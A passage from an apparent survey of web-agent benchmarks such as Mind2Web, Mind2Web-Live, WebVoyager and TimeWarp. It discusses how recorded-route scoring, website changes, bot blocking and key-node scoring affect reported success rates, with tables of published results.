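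Other researchers still run the full test with all four metrics. El Hattami and colleagues used it in June 2026 as a secondary check on whether workflows that an agent had saved from earlier tasks would help on new sites. Their system got 45.0% of cross-task steps right and completed 4.7% of the tasks, which is below MindAct's results from 2023. The lower scores don't show that agents got worse, because MindAct's best model trained on 1,009 recordings by the same pool of workers, many on the same sites, and may have learned the workers' habits as well as how to use a website. A system without that training has to guess which of several reasonable actions a particular worker took.

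The names of the splits no longer always mean what they did in 2023. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) let agents build up a memory of lessons from a set of tasks and then tested them on those same tasks, so the "cross-task" tasks in their results were not new to the memory. Without memory, their agent got 34.2% of cross-task steps right and completed 3.6% of the tasks, compared with 43.2% and 4.8% with the best memory. These scores aren't comparable with scores on unseen tasks.

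How the pages are prepared also affects scores. Gan and colleagues cropped each page's screenshot so that the correct element was visible, and marked at most 64 elements for the agent to choose from. Their main results exclude the 372 steps, about 6% of the total, whose correct element they couldn't show. Their larger model got 50.4% of the remaining cross-task steps right, or about 47% if the 86 steps excluded from that split count as failures. They also report results with the excluded steps counted as failures, which are the ones to compare with other papers' results.

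Mind2Web also provides training data. Gan and colleagues trained on its 7,320 recorded training steps and far more from other collections. *Prior-as-Skill* (2026) turned 97 recordings from 34 websites into quizzes in which a model must pick the next action. *TabAgent* (2026) split the agent's decision into two classification problems, choosing the type of operation and choosing the element, and scored them separately.

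## Do scores on recorded pages predict success on the live site?

Scores on recorded pages predict success on live sites only loosely. Two research groups ran the same agents on Mind2Web's recorded pages and on live websites. Agents built on general-purpose models such as GPT-4 completed more tasks live than on the recordings, and an agent trained on Mind2Web lost its lead over them. The results differed partly because the test on recorded pages accepts only one route through each task, and partly because the websites had changed and the scoring rules were different.

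### One recorded route

*Mind2Web* acknowledges that a task fails as soon as the agent takes an action that isn't in the recording, even if that action belongs to another valid route. How much this lowers an agent's score depends on how its route differs from the recorded one.

In the minivan task, the recorded order is date, then vehicle type. An agent that picks the vehicle type first fails the whole task but only one of its steps. The next test item shows the form with the date already set, so the agent picks the vehicle type and passes that step.

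If the annotator opened a menu, then picked a category and a subcategory, an agent that tries to type the product's name into a search box instead could fail all three steps. An agent that clicks on each text box before typing fails once per box, because the recorded action is to type (for example, "type Brooklyn") and a click doesn't match it.

Zheng and colleagues report a case in which the annotator clicked "More" on one page and "Natural products database" on the next. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, instead chose a link on the first page called "Natural products information". This counts as an error, even though the link leads directly to the target page.

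Deng and colleagues' rule for equivalent elements, which treats a button and the text inside it as the same target, is a partial fix. They checked 100 cases by hand and found that it worked as intended. But it covers only elements that overlap on the page, so it wouldn't help any of the agents above.

### What looser marking changes

Shen, Jain and colleagues (2024) measured part of the effect in *ScribeAgent*. They trained language models on recordings of people's everyday work on more than 250 web domains, collected by Scribe, whose software turns such recordings into step-by-step guides. They then tested the models on Mind2Web without training them on it.

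Many of the errors were harmless. The agent often chose an element nested inside the recorded one, or a different control with the same function, such as a page number where the annotator had clicked "next page". It also tended to click text boxes before typing. Under Deng and colleagues' rule, choosing a nested element should have counted as correct, but Shen and colleagues report that the scoring marked it wrong.

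Their larger model got 51.2% of cross-task steps right when it worked from MindAct's list of candidate elements, almost the same as MindAct's best model (52.0%). Yet it completed none of the tasks, while MindAct completed 5.2%. The model's tendency to click first may explain much of this, since it makes every task that involves typing fail.

Shen and colleagues then relaxed the scoring for a version of the test in which the model writes out the target element without a candidate list. They accepted nested elements and any element with the same type and text as the recorded one, and they converted clicks on text boxes into typing. The larger model's step success rate rose from 35.6% to 52.0% in the cross-task split, from 32.5% to 59.8% on new websites, and from 37.3% to 52.9% in new domains. Its task success rate rose from zero to 5.7%, 11.8% and 10.8% in the same three splits.

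The relaxed scores may be somewhat too high. One page in Zheng and colleagues' tests has three identical "Schedule" buttons, and the looser rule would accept any of them. The rule also does not relax the required order of steps, such as whether a person booking a flight enters the destination or the date first, so Shen and colleagues also tested their agent on WebArena.

### Ninety tasks on live websites

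Zheng and colleagues tested agents on 90 tasks, 30 from each of Mind2Web's three test splits, first on the recorded pages and then on the live sites. In the live runs, a person watched every step, stopped the agent from logging in or submitting anything final, and decided whether it had completed the task. The researchers updated dates in the requests and replaced tasks that website changes had made invalid.

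SeeAct uses GPT-4V to look at a screenshot and describe the next action in words. It then chooses the matching page element from a list of candidates. In a second version, a person carried out the described action, to test GPT-4V's planning without errors in choosing elements. The table gives the number of tasks completed out of 90.

| Agent | Recorded pages | Recorded pages, one wrong step allowed | Live sites |
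|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL, trained on Mind2Web | 4 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-4, text only | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| SeeAct | 3 | 11 | 34 |
| SeeAct, with a person carrying out its actions | 12 | 25 | 46 |

SeeAct completed 3 tasks on the recordings and 34 on the live sites. Its step success rate also poorly predicted how it would compare with other agents. Flan-T5 XL got more steps right than SeeAct on all three full test splits, including 53.5% against 40.2% on the cross-task split, but SeeAct completed about four times as many live tasks. In a sample of 90, the gap between SeeAct's 34 and Flan-T5 XL's 8 is much too large to be due to chance, though the gap between GPT-4's 12 and Flan-T5 XL's 8 could be.

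Allowing one wrong step on the recordings doesn't reliably correct for the missing routes. With that allowance, GPT-4 has 11 successes on the recordings and 12 live, but Flan-T5 XL has 22 and 8, and SeeAct has 11 and 34.

The live scores are probably higher than these agents would have achieved unattended, because the researchers closed pop-up advertisements by hand. The tasks were also fairly short, with 37 of the 90 taking four recorded actions or fewer, and all the agents did worse on longer ones. SeeAct also had an advantage because it could press Enter and declare a task finished, while the other two agents could only click, type and select.

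### Forty tasks about a year later

Pan and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024. They randomly chose 40 of the 104 tasks in the Mind2Web-Live test set, which come from Mind2Web's cross-task split. For the live runs, they counted a task as complete if the agent reached all of the task's key nodes, which are the states or actions that every valid route should pass through. The completion rate is the share of key nodes reached.

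| Agent | Step success rate, recorded | Tasks completed, recorded | Completion rate, live | Tasks completed, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct, trained on Mind2Web | 44.3% | 4 (10.0%) | 25.5% | 3 (7.5%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 1 (2.5%) | 35.4% | 4 (10.0%) |
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 2 (5.0%) | 41.1% | 4 (10.0%) |

Pan and colleagues conclude that the trained model doesn't carry over well to the web a year later, and that the ranking of the three agents reversed. The task counts are too small to support these conclusions on their own. An agent that completes 4 of 40 tasks could plausibly have a true success rate between about 4% and 23%, and MindAct's count fell by one task, from 4 to 3.

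GPT-3.5's rise from 1 task passed on the recordings to 4 live is also weak evidence. At best, it passed the same task again live, plus three that it had failed on the recordings. If the two tests were equally hard, three such differences would all favor the same test one time in four.

Live scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the agent. On the full test set, GPT-3.5 completed 16.5% of the tasks when run from a US IP address and 8.65% when run from a UK one. That difference is about as large as GPT-3.5's gain between the recorded and live tests.

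The completion rates are better evidence. Mind2Web-Live tasks have 4.5 key nodes on average, so 40 tasks contain about 180, and GPT-4 reached roughly 28 more of them than MindAct. Key nodes in the same task aren't independent, because an agent that misses an early one may never reach the rest. Still, MindAct had by far the highest step success rate on the recordings and the lowest completion rate on the live sites, so the reversal is probably real.

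### Why the two tests disagree

Strict matching lowers scores on recorded pages. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* notes that people checking an agent's work often score it higher than a comparison with one recorded path does. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) calls offline task success a lower bound on true success. This is sound if the website hasn't changed, because an agent that matched every recorded step would receive the same pages on the live site, would normally take the same actions, and would only have to stop at the right moment. The lower bound no longer holds if the website has changed.

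Websites change after their pages are recorded, and this lowers live scores. When Pan and colleagues revisited 780 Mind2Web tasks about a year after its release, 96 were no longer possible. They removed those tasks before drawing their sample of 40, so impossible tasks can't explain MindAct's result. Redesigned pages could still explain it, especially since MindAct had learned the old designs.

Training on the recorded sites mainly improves scores on the recorded pages. Pan and colleagues' tasks come from websites that MindAct had trained on, so knowing the old layouts and the workers' habits would raise its score on the recordings. On the live sites, the layouts may have changed, and matching a worker's habits does not raise the score.

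MindAct's training examples also always came with a correct history, so it had no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. General-purpose models can sometimes recover. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a form rejected a phone number and GPT-4V proposed correcting it before continuing. But models trained on recordings don't always do worse on live sites. In their study, Flan-T5 XL completed 4 tasks on recorded pages and 8 on live sites. Two-thirds of the study's tasks came from websites the model had not trained on, and the researchers had replaced the invalid tasks.

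The offline and live scores are hard to compare directly because they follow different scoring rules. The average Mind2Web-Live task takes 8.4 recorded steps but has only 4.5 key nodes, so an agent has fewer requirements to meet in the live test. Some of the GPT models' gains could come from this alone. Pan and colleagues also report results with one error allowed, but one key node in the live test is a larger share of the task than one recorded step in the offline test. Zheng and colleagues' live scores instead depend on a person's verdict.

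Neither study can separate these causes. Researchers could rule out changed pages by recording new reference trajectories on the day of the live test. If they then scored the same live attempts both by key nodes and against the new recordings, any remaining difference in task success would come from the scoring rule. Comparing trained and untrained agents on those tasks would show how much familiarity with the old pages matters.

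### Recording more than one valid action

The single reference also causes problems in reinforcement learning on recorded pages, because a model that takes a valid but unrecorded action gets the same low reward as one that makes a mistake. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, found that this makes step scores on recorded pages a weak predictor of live task success during training, since a model can get better at copying annotators without getting better at completing tasks. They strengthened the link between step scores and live success by penalizing the model for moving too far from a reference version of itself and by giving less weight to unreliable negative signals.

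Another approach is to record more of the valid actions. *LiteGUI* (2026) gives the example of a file manager where a user can create a folder with a menu, a toolbar icon or a keyboard shortcut. Its training method compares the model's action with every listed alternative and keeps the highest score.

*ElderBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones for older adults, applies a similar idea to whole tasks. Annotators record several ways of doing each task, and the researchers merge the recordings into a graph in which matching screens become a single point. An agent passes if its actions lead to the final screen and it then declares the task finished. It can switch between recorded routes wherever they share a screen, but it fails if it takes a route that no annotator recorded.

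## What happens to a benchmark when the websites change?

When a website changes, a task on it may become impossible, or it may still be possible but have an outdated stored answer or scoring rule. Either way, an unchanged agent gets a lower score. Published figures imply that about 5% to 27% of tasks go out of date each year, depending on what the researchers counted. Maintainers can repair or replace those tasks, but later agents then take a different test from earlier ones.

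### What breaks

The simplest way a task becomes impossible is that its dates pass. One task in WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, is to find a hotel in Bali from January 1 to January 4, 2024. No booking site can offer those nights any more. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark in *Emergence WebVoyager* and counted more than 75 tasks with fixed dates. A task also becomes impossible when a website closes the service it needs. If Menards withdrew its online rebate tracker, every agent would fail the task of tracking a rebate there.

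New stock, prices and facts make stored answers wrong. One task in Ishmam and Marino's TimeWarp, which runs on sites the researchers host, is to order the cheapest nuts in the shop. The stored answer is one product's confirmation code. On a live shop, if a price cut made another brand the cheapest, an agent that bought the right nuts would fail. Another task asks who the mayor of New York City is, according to an encyclopedia article. The stored answer is Eric Adams, whose term ended in December 2025.

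A scoring rule can break when a website changes its layout or addresses, even if the task is no harder. In Mind2Web-Live, one task is to add all the extra content for the game Dota 2 to the shopping cart on Steam. The rule checks whether the agent clicked the element at a stored position in the page's code, inside the second box of the purchase area. If Steam inserted another box above that one, the button would look and work the same, but clicking it would no longer score. Another task is to find limousine parking with free wifi on Yelp, and its rule checks for "WiFi.free" in the web address. If Yelp renamed that label, every correct search would fail the check. Pan and colleagues use addresses for key nodes where they can, because addresses usually stay the same when the layout changes.

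Other changes get in the agent's way. A pop-up advertisement can cover a button the agent needs. A site that detects possible automated traffic may show a CAPTCHA or refuse access, as Amazon and the Cambridge Dictionary now sometimes do, although WebVoyager tried to avoid such sites. The sports site ESPN may leave ice hockey off its home page for visitors from some countries, which adds steps to any hockey task. The time of day can also affect a task. One WebVoyager task asks for locksmiths in Texas City that are open now but not open 24 hours, and late at night there may be none.

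### How fast tasks go out of date

There are three measurements of how many tasks from the Mind2Web family have expired. They can be compared by assuming that the same share of the remaining tasks expires each year. If a share *s* has expired after *t* years, the yearly rate is 1 − (1 − *s*)^(1/*t*).

| Tasks checked | What counted | Period | Share | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 from Mind2Web, none with dates or times | no longer possible | about 1 year | 12.3% (96) | about 12% |
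| 542 in Mind2Web-Live | no longer possible | 3 months | 1.3% (7) | about 5% |
| 542 in Mind2Web-Live | no longer possible, or recorded steps had changed | 3 months | 3.3% (18) | about 13% |
| 650 drawn at random from Mind2Web | invalid, or recorded steps out of date | about 2 years | 47% | about 27% |

The first three rows come from Pan and colleagues and the last from Xue and colleagues.

The 27% rate is the highest partly because the sample included tasks with dates, which Pan and colleagues had left out. It also includes tasks that are still possible but whose recorded steps no longer match the site. Xue and colleagues report these together with the invalid tasks, so the share of impossible tasks is unknown.

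The first two rows use the same definition but give 12% and 5%. The tasks in Mind2Web-Live had just passed a check on the live sites, so the most fragile ones were already gone. The 5% is also based on a count of only seven, which is consistent with a true yearly rate of about 2% to 10%. The 12% may be slightly too high, since some Mind2Web recordings date from March 2023, several months before the dataset's release. Over 15 months, the same loss is about 10% a year.

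The rate that matters depends on how a benchmark scores its tasks. Changed steps don't affect the original Mind2Web, because it uses saved pages, but they can break a key node in Mind2Web-Live. Online-Mind2Web uses a model judge that has no stored steps to match, so its main problems are tasks that become impossible and sites that block the agent.

### The same agent in different countries

Pan and colleagues ran one agent, built on GPT-3.5, on the Mind2Web-Live test set with different locations, operating systems and browsers.

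| Setup | Completion rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Windows, Chrome | 40.2% | 16.5% |
| United States, Windows, Firefox | 42.1% | 20.2% |
| United States, Linux | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Singapore, Windows, Chrome | 42.3% | 21.2% |
| United Kingdom, Windows, Chrome | 23.6% | 8.65% |

The agent's completion rate fell by 16.6 points after the move to the United Kingdom. That drop is nearly twice the gap between GPT-3.5 (40.2%) and GPT-4 (48.8%) in Pan and colleagues' main comparison, and larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six models there.

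The other differences are small enough to be chance. Pan and colleagues ran each model in the main comparison three times, and the standard deviation of the completion rate was between 0.4 and 3.6 points. The first row of the table is an average of three such runs. The other rows look like single runs, because their task success rates match whole numbers of tasks out of 104, such as 9 for the United Kingdom. Firefox and Linux may therefore have no effect on the score.

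The test doesn't show why the agent did worse from the United Kingdom. Being outside the United States doesn't explain it alone, since the agent did as well from Singapore as from the United States. The British run took 7.8 steps for each key node it reached, compared with 3.0 in the American run with the same browser. Cookie-consent banners could account for some of the extra steps, and American shops may also have redirected or refused British visitors.

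Akkil and colleagues compared 11 evaluations on WebVoyager. Eight did not state where the agent ran, and in two of the other three it ran from India. Akkil and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both recommend testing from the United States, which makes scores easier to compare but does not show how well an agent would work for a user in London.

### Blocked agents

When a website blocks an agent, the agent's failure may have little to do with its skill. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) measured how often sites block automated visitors by sending two of them to 555 merchants' websites. One was a simple program that fetches pages, the other was a browser without a visible window, and both identified themselves as automated. Neither could read the home page at 105 sites (18.9%). This share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail and 43% for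 travel, although the travel group had only 35 sites.

These figures don't translate directly into failure rates for web agents. An agent in an ordinary-looking browser may get through where a self-declared program cannot. But a site that shows its home page may still block the pages further in. Three of the four large merchants that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined in detail blocked self-declared programs from the pages with the offers.

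The service that hosts the browser can greatly affect results on live sites. *Fara-7B* (2025) describes how Microsoft researchers generated training examples by having a system of AI agents attempt tasks on these sites. When they ran the browser through Browserbase, a commercial hosting service, the share of tasks that produced a usable example rose from 9% to 35% for shopping and from 3% to 11% for flights. On WebVoyager, the service added only 2 percentage points to the system's success rate. Allowing another attempt after a browser or website error had already added 4.

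Evaluators also disagree about how to count a block. *Agent-E* (2024) treated a CAPTCHA as a failure, while most of the evaluations that Akkil and colleagues compared do not state a rule. Akkil and colleagues let a person solve a CAPTCHA for the agent, and they let the agent retry after a block or an outage but never after its own mistake. These rules isolate the agent's skill, but they produce a higher score than a user would see if the agent worked alone, and somebody has to watch the runs.

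### Repairing a live benchmark

Pan and colleagues look for breakage by replaying old recordings. For each step of a task, their tool stores the type of action, the element's position in the page's code, its text or value, and its coordinates on the screen. Software repeats these steps on the live site at regular intervals, using several of those details to find an element that has moved. It reports any step or key node that no longer works, and a person checks the report. They made 18 repairs in three months, each taking about half the human work of annotating the task originally. At that pace, keeping 542 tasks current takes as much work each year as annotating about 36 new ones. The replay follows only one route through each task, so it can miss a change that affects agents taking another.

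Replacing expired tasks keeps a benchmark at full size. When a task in Online-Mind2Web expires, Xue and colleagues promise to replace it with one of similar difficulty, measured by the number of steps a person needs. But two eight-step tasks can differ a lot in difficulty if one involves a date picker and the other only links. Akkil and colleagues would instead remove the expired task and recalculate every earlier score without it. That is fairer to older agents, but it requires the result of each task from every past evaluation.

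Both groups also have to decide how to handle sites that block bots. Xue and colleagues left out tasks on sites with strong bot protection when they built Online-Mind2Web. This removes a source of error but biases the benchmark toward sites that are easier for agents to access. If de Valois-Franklin and colleagues' figures are typical, the exclusion most affects travel and shopping, two of the main uses of web agents. *Surfer 2* instead reports switching between internet addresses to avoid blocks and sending every task that relied on Google to Bing, so its agent ran some tasks on a different search engine from the one the benchmark specifies.

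Replacing expired dates can change how hard a task is. *Agent-E* moved them eight months later. An agent using a calendar that shows one month at a time then has to click forward once for each month in between, so the same request is harder in January than in July. Akkil and colleagues wrote the dates as formulas, which a script fills in on the day of the test. The Bali hotel task, for example, is now for a stay that starts 20 days after the run and ends four days later. A small difference remains, because the start date falls in the next month if the test runs on the 15th but not if it runs on the 5th. The team also changed "open now" to "open at 10.00AM" in the locksmith task.

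Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the average of three runs per model on each live benchmark, which triples the cost. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) uses three runs per agent on hosted sites but only one on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. Repetition can't correct for anything that affects all the runs alike, such as a site that is blocking agents that week.

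### Scores from different months

Akkil and colleagues report that WebVoyager's creators have not actively maintained it, and that the developers of agents such as Convergence, Skyvern 2.0 and Browser Use have each made their own repairs and tested on their own version.

| Evaluation | Tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 643 | |
| Convergence | 640 | 3 tasks dropped |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | 8 dropped, others reworded |
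| *Fara-7B* | about 595 | about 48 dropped, 50 given new dates |
| *Surfer 2* | 590 | Google tasks moved to Bing |
| Browser Use | 588 | 55 dropped as impossible |
| Pham-Dinh and colleagues | 536 | dates moved three years later |

Some of these changes made the test easier. Akkil and colleagues judged that many of the 55 tasks Browser Use dropped were hard but possible. Browser Use reported 89% on the remaining 588 tasks. If it had failed all 55, its score on the full set would have been 81%. Skyvern's developers changed a request for a five-star chocolate chip cookie recipe to a request for one rated at least 4.5, so an agent no longer has to search several pages of results.

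Pham-Dinh and colleagues found that the same agent scored 60.3% on the full WebVoyager task set and 69.2% on their reduced one. They also cut Online-Mind2Web from 300 tasks to 280.

Scores fall when nobody maintains a benchmark. Suppose an agent completes 60% of the tasks today. If 5% to 12% of all the tasks become impossible within a year, and those tasks are as difficult on average as the rest, the same agent will score between 53% and 57%. Leading agents often differ by only a few points, so a year without maintenance could reverse their order.

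Scores from different months are comparable only when the difference is large or the conditions match closely. A developer can check a comparison by rerunning the older agent alongside the new one, from the same location and on the same tasks. This works only while the older agent is available, and a company can change or withdraw a commercial agent at any time.

Even a careful repeat of a benchmark can leave the cause of a difference in scores unclear. OpenAI reported that its Operator agent scored 87% on WebVoyager, while Akkil and colleagues measured 68.6% on their revised version. They fixed the dates and wrote explicit rules for success, but they also replaced easy tasks with harder ones and required the agent to stay on a named website. Because they made these changes together, the 18-point drop doesn't show how much of the original score was inflated.

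### TimeWarp's alternative

Ishmam and Marino argue that live websites are a poor place to study how agents cope with change. Redesigns happen over years, so researchers would have to repeat the same experiment for years, and content changes during that time would make the reference answers unreliable. Nobody can rerun a past test after the site is updated. Ishmam and Marino also expect bot checks to become stricter. Old pages in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine don't solve the problem, because an agent soon reaches a page that nobody archived, and the archive limits how fast a program can load pages.

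The first objection concerns research on how websites change. Live sites are still the most direct way to test whether an agent can do a task today.

TimeWarp consists of three hosted sites: an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop with about 1.18 million products. Each site has six designs with the same content. The benchmark repeats its 231 goals for each design, which makes 1,386 tasks. Five of the designs follow the history of the web, and the sixth is a plain modern page. The first encyclopedia design offers no suggestions as the agent types a search. In the fifth news design, the agent must click a magnifying-glass icon before it can type a search, and agents often try to type first. Because only the design varies, new stock or an expired date can't explain a difference in score between two versions.

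People completed 97.1% of the test tasks in every version, so none of the designs was too awkward for a human. The success rate of Qwen-3 VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, varied much more. Across the six versions, it ranged from 20.4% to 27.8% when the model worked from HTML, and from 2.6% to 21.4% when it worked from screenshots with numbered labels on the page elements.

Ishmam and Marino also trained a smaller model, Qwen-3 4B, on successful attempts by GPT-5 and tested it on all six designs. The table gives success rates in percent.

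| Designs used in training | 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (current) | 6 (plain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| 5 only | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on only the oldest design lowered the model's success on the current one from 18.8% to 9.7%, and the loss grew steadily with the distance between designs. This makes it more likely that redesigned pages contributed to MindAct's poor results on live sites. Training on five designs helped even on the unseen sixth. Some of that gain probably came from having about five times as many examples, since Ishmam and Marino found that results from this kind of training keep improving with more data.

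This control limits the benchmark to three sites, because each costs about six times as much to build as an ordinary hosted one. Social media, office tools, streaming and government portals are missing. Another limitation is that the older designs are reconstructions. Ishmam and Marino could not find individual Wikipedia pages from 2001, so they inferred the article layout from that year's main page.

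TimeWarp also leaves out most of the problems that break live benchmarks. Its shop never runs out of stock, its services never close, every visitor sees the same page, and there are no CAPTCHAs. A high score on all six designs would show that an agent can handle a redesign, but an airline's website could still block it.

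## How does Mind2Web-Live give credit for progress?

Mind2Web-Live gives an agent credit for each key node it reaches. A key node is a state or action that the task requires, such as a list of results with the right filter applied. The agent can take any route between key nodes. After each step, the WebCanvas software checks the page and the agent's action against rules that annotators stored for that task.

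The 542 tasks have 2,439 key nodes in total. Most published scores come from the 104 test tasks, and the other 438 form a training set. *NaviQAte* (2024), which describes a rival agent, lists 38 shopping, 35 travel and 31 entertainment tasks in the test set. None of the 104 tasks come from Mind2Web's service or information domains, because Pan and colleagues drew them from the cross-task split, which leaves those domains out.

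### How annotators choose key nodes

Several of the paper's authors and five senior computer science students annotated the tasks. An annotator carried out each task on the live site while a browser extension recorded the actions. The annotator then marked the key nodes and wrote a rule for each, and two other team members reviewed the choice of nodes.

Annotators had to decide whether each recorded step was necessary. *NaviQAte* uses the example of finding a men's black blazer in size L and adding it to a wishlist. A shopper could open the "Clothing" category or type "Blazer" into the search box, so neither action is necessary. Choosing size L is necessary either way.

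The annotators checked whether the result of each necessary step appeared in the page's URL. If it did, the key node was the state after the step, and the rule checked the URL. Otherwise, the rule checked the element the agent clicked or the text it entered.

This preference for addresses lets agents earn credit by more routes. If the shop adds "size=L" to the address, an agent can tick a box, pick from a menu or go straight to the filtered page, and all three reach the key node. If the shop updates the list without changing the address, the rule has to name a specific control, and an agent that uses a different one gets no credit. How many routes earn credit therefore depends partly on how each website works.

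### How the software checks a key node

A rule can require an exact match, require the address or text to include a certain string, or have a language model compare meanings.

The position rule in the Dota 2 task is an exact match. The address rule in the Yelp parking task is an include match, so the address must contain the required part but can otherwise be anything. Rules about an element's position always need an exact match, while rules about addresses and entered text can use any of the three kinds of match.

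Pan and colleagues illustrate semantic matching with a task to find a large Uniqlo store in Washington that has kids' and maternity products. A language model checks the text the agent entered to decide whether the agent is searching for Washington, D.C. "Washington DC" and "District of Columbia" should both pass, whereas an exact match would accept at most one.

The language model has instructions to give 1 if the text fits the rule, 0 if it is unrelated, and a decimal if it is related but not the same. "Brooklyn" should get 0 if the rule is that the place is New York, but 1 if the rule is that the place is *in* New York. When the rule calls for red clothes, the suggested scores are 0.85 for "bright red clothing" and 0.5 for "green clothes". The annotator's wording therefore matters a great deal. The treatment of decimals does too, because half a point for green clothes would be too generous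 to an agent that had ignored the requested color.

Matching by meaning also cannot correct an annotator's reading of the request. The Uniqlo task mentions only "Washington", which could mean the state. An agent that looked for stores there would be interpreting the task reasonably but would still miss the key node.

The original checks relied on the agent naming the element it was acting on. An agent that works from screenshots and clicks at a point on the screen doesn't name an element. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues released a version that detects clicks and typing through the browser, so it can also score these agents.

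### Three scores for one attempt

If an agent reaches *k* of a task's *n* key nodes in *s* steps, the attempt has these scores:

- completion rate = *k* / *n*
- task success = 1 if *k* = *n*, otherwise 0
- efficiency score = *s* / *k*, where lower is better

In Pan and colleagues' main example, the task is to find the top-rated upcoming adventure movies on Rotten Tomatoes, a film review site. The task's three key nodes are opening the list of upcoming movies, filtering it by the adventure genre, and sorting it by popularity.

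Suppose three agents attempt the task. Agent A opens the site, clicks through to upcoming movies, opens the genre menu, picks "Adventure", opens the sorting menu and picks popularity. Agent B finds the list of upcoming movies through Google, sorts it, and then filters by genre. Agent C follows A's route as far as "Adventure", then opens two movies, returning to the list after each, but never sorts the list.

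| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Key nodes reached | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Completion rate | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Task success | yes | yes | no |
| Efficiency score | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Scoring against a single reference trajectory would give different results. Suppose A's route were the recording and a program compared the other routes with it step by step, as in Mind2Web. B would miss the first step, because it searched Google, and the step where the recording opens the genre menu. If it followed the recording everywhere else, it would get 4 of 6 steps right. C would miss the step where it opened a movie instead of the sorting menu. The recorded page for the next step would already show that menu open, so C might well pick popularity and finish with 5 of 6. B and C would both fail the task, and C could have the higher step success rate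 even though only B produced the requested list.

The key nodes give the right result for B, but the third one is debatable because it accepts only sorting by popularity, and the request can be read in more than one way. A popular movie isn't necessarily a highly rated one, and Rotten Tomatoes is best known for its critics' scores. An agent that sorted by those scores would follow the words "top-rated" more closely, yet it would fail. On the other hand, upcoming movies often have few or no reviews, so popularity may have been the most useful order available.

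### Averages and efficiency

For a whole test set, the completion rate pools the key nodes from all tasks, so a task with eight key nodes counts four times as much as a task with two. *Explorer* (2025), which trained small web agents on generated examples, reports both this rate and an average that counts each task equally. GPT-4o scored 52.8% on the pooled rate and 58.5% on the average, which means it did better on tasks with few key nodes. *Explorer* calls the second figure the "average step success rate", but it is unrelated to Mind2Web's step success rate.

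The efficiency score measures wasted steps, but it is useful only alongside the completion rate because it can make an agent that gives up look good. If C had stopped as soon as it reached the list of upcoming movies, it would have reached one key node in two steps, for an efficiency score of 2.0, equal to A's. An attempt that reaches no key nodes has no efficiency score, because the formula would divide by zero.

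In August 2024, Pan and colleagues added a score that divides the cost in dollars by the number of key nodes reached. GPT-4o reached 51.4% of the key nodes at about 14 cents each, while GPT-4o mini reached 42.9% at 0.4 cents each.

### The first results

Pan and colleagues tested 18 models with the same agent software in 2024. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Completion rate | Task success rate | Efficiency score |
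|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48.8% | 23.1% | 2.47 |
| Claude Sonnet (June 2024) | 47.9% | 22.1% | 2.92 |
| GPT-4o | 47.6% | 22.1% | 2.88 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.3% | 14.4% | 3.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.2% | 16.5% | 3.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.4% | 16.3% | 4.27 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 24.5% | 10.6% | 8.34 |

GPT-4 reached nearly half the key nodes but completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks. If all tasks had the same number of key nodes, it would have reached about a third of the key nodes in the tasks it failed. The key-node completion rate includes this partial progress, while task success alone treats an agent that fails on the last filter the same as one that never finds the site.

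The two measures can rank models differently. Claude 3 Opus reached more key nodes than Claude 3 Haiku but completed about two fewer of the 104 tasks. That difference is small, so the key-node completion rates are the better evidence here.

GPT-4's efficiency score of 2.47 steps per key node is not far from the roughly 1.9 in the human recordings. But agents in these runs had a limit of 1.5 times the length of the human recording, which prevented very long attempts. They also had no "stop" action, so the results don't show whether an agent knows when it has finished.

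The agent software also made a difference. Pan and colleagues normally had the model write out its reasoning before each action, a method called ReAct. Without this step, GPT-3.5's success rate rose from 16.5% to 22.1%, while GPT-4's fell by one percentage point. The same release of GPT-4o succeeded on 22.1% of the tasks in the original paper and on 28.8% in later results from the project. This gain of seven tasks must be due to changes in the software or the websites, or to chance.

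### Would the last key node have been enough?

Pan and colleagues found that the last key node proved the task was done for only 46 of the 104 tasks in the test set, so a benchmark cannot rely on that node alone to measure success. In the Rotten Tomatoes task, for example, sorting by popularity does not prove that the agent selected the adventure genre. They concluded that checking only the final state or outcome is inadequate on websites that testers cannot reset.

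The count supports a narrower conclusion, because the last key node usually checks one thing, while a check on the final page can cover several. If the address of a Rotten Tomatoes page lists the section, genre and sort order, one rule could verify all three at the end. It would take a closer look at the 58 remaining tasks to find out how many can't be verified from the final page alone.

Checking during the task is still safer on a public site, because testers can't access the site's data and the evidence for an earlier choice may no longer be on screen at the end.

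### Feeding progress signals back to the agent

Key nodes could also help an agent during the attempt by showing how far it has got. Pan and colleagues tested this on a random sample of 130 tasks from the full dataset. They added a second model, called a reward module, to assess the agent's progress. The module received the history and the current page, gave a score from 1 to 10 with a reason, and reported whether the task was in progress, finished or stuck in a loop.

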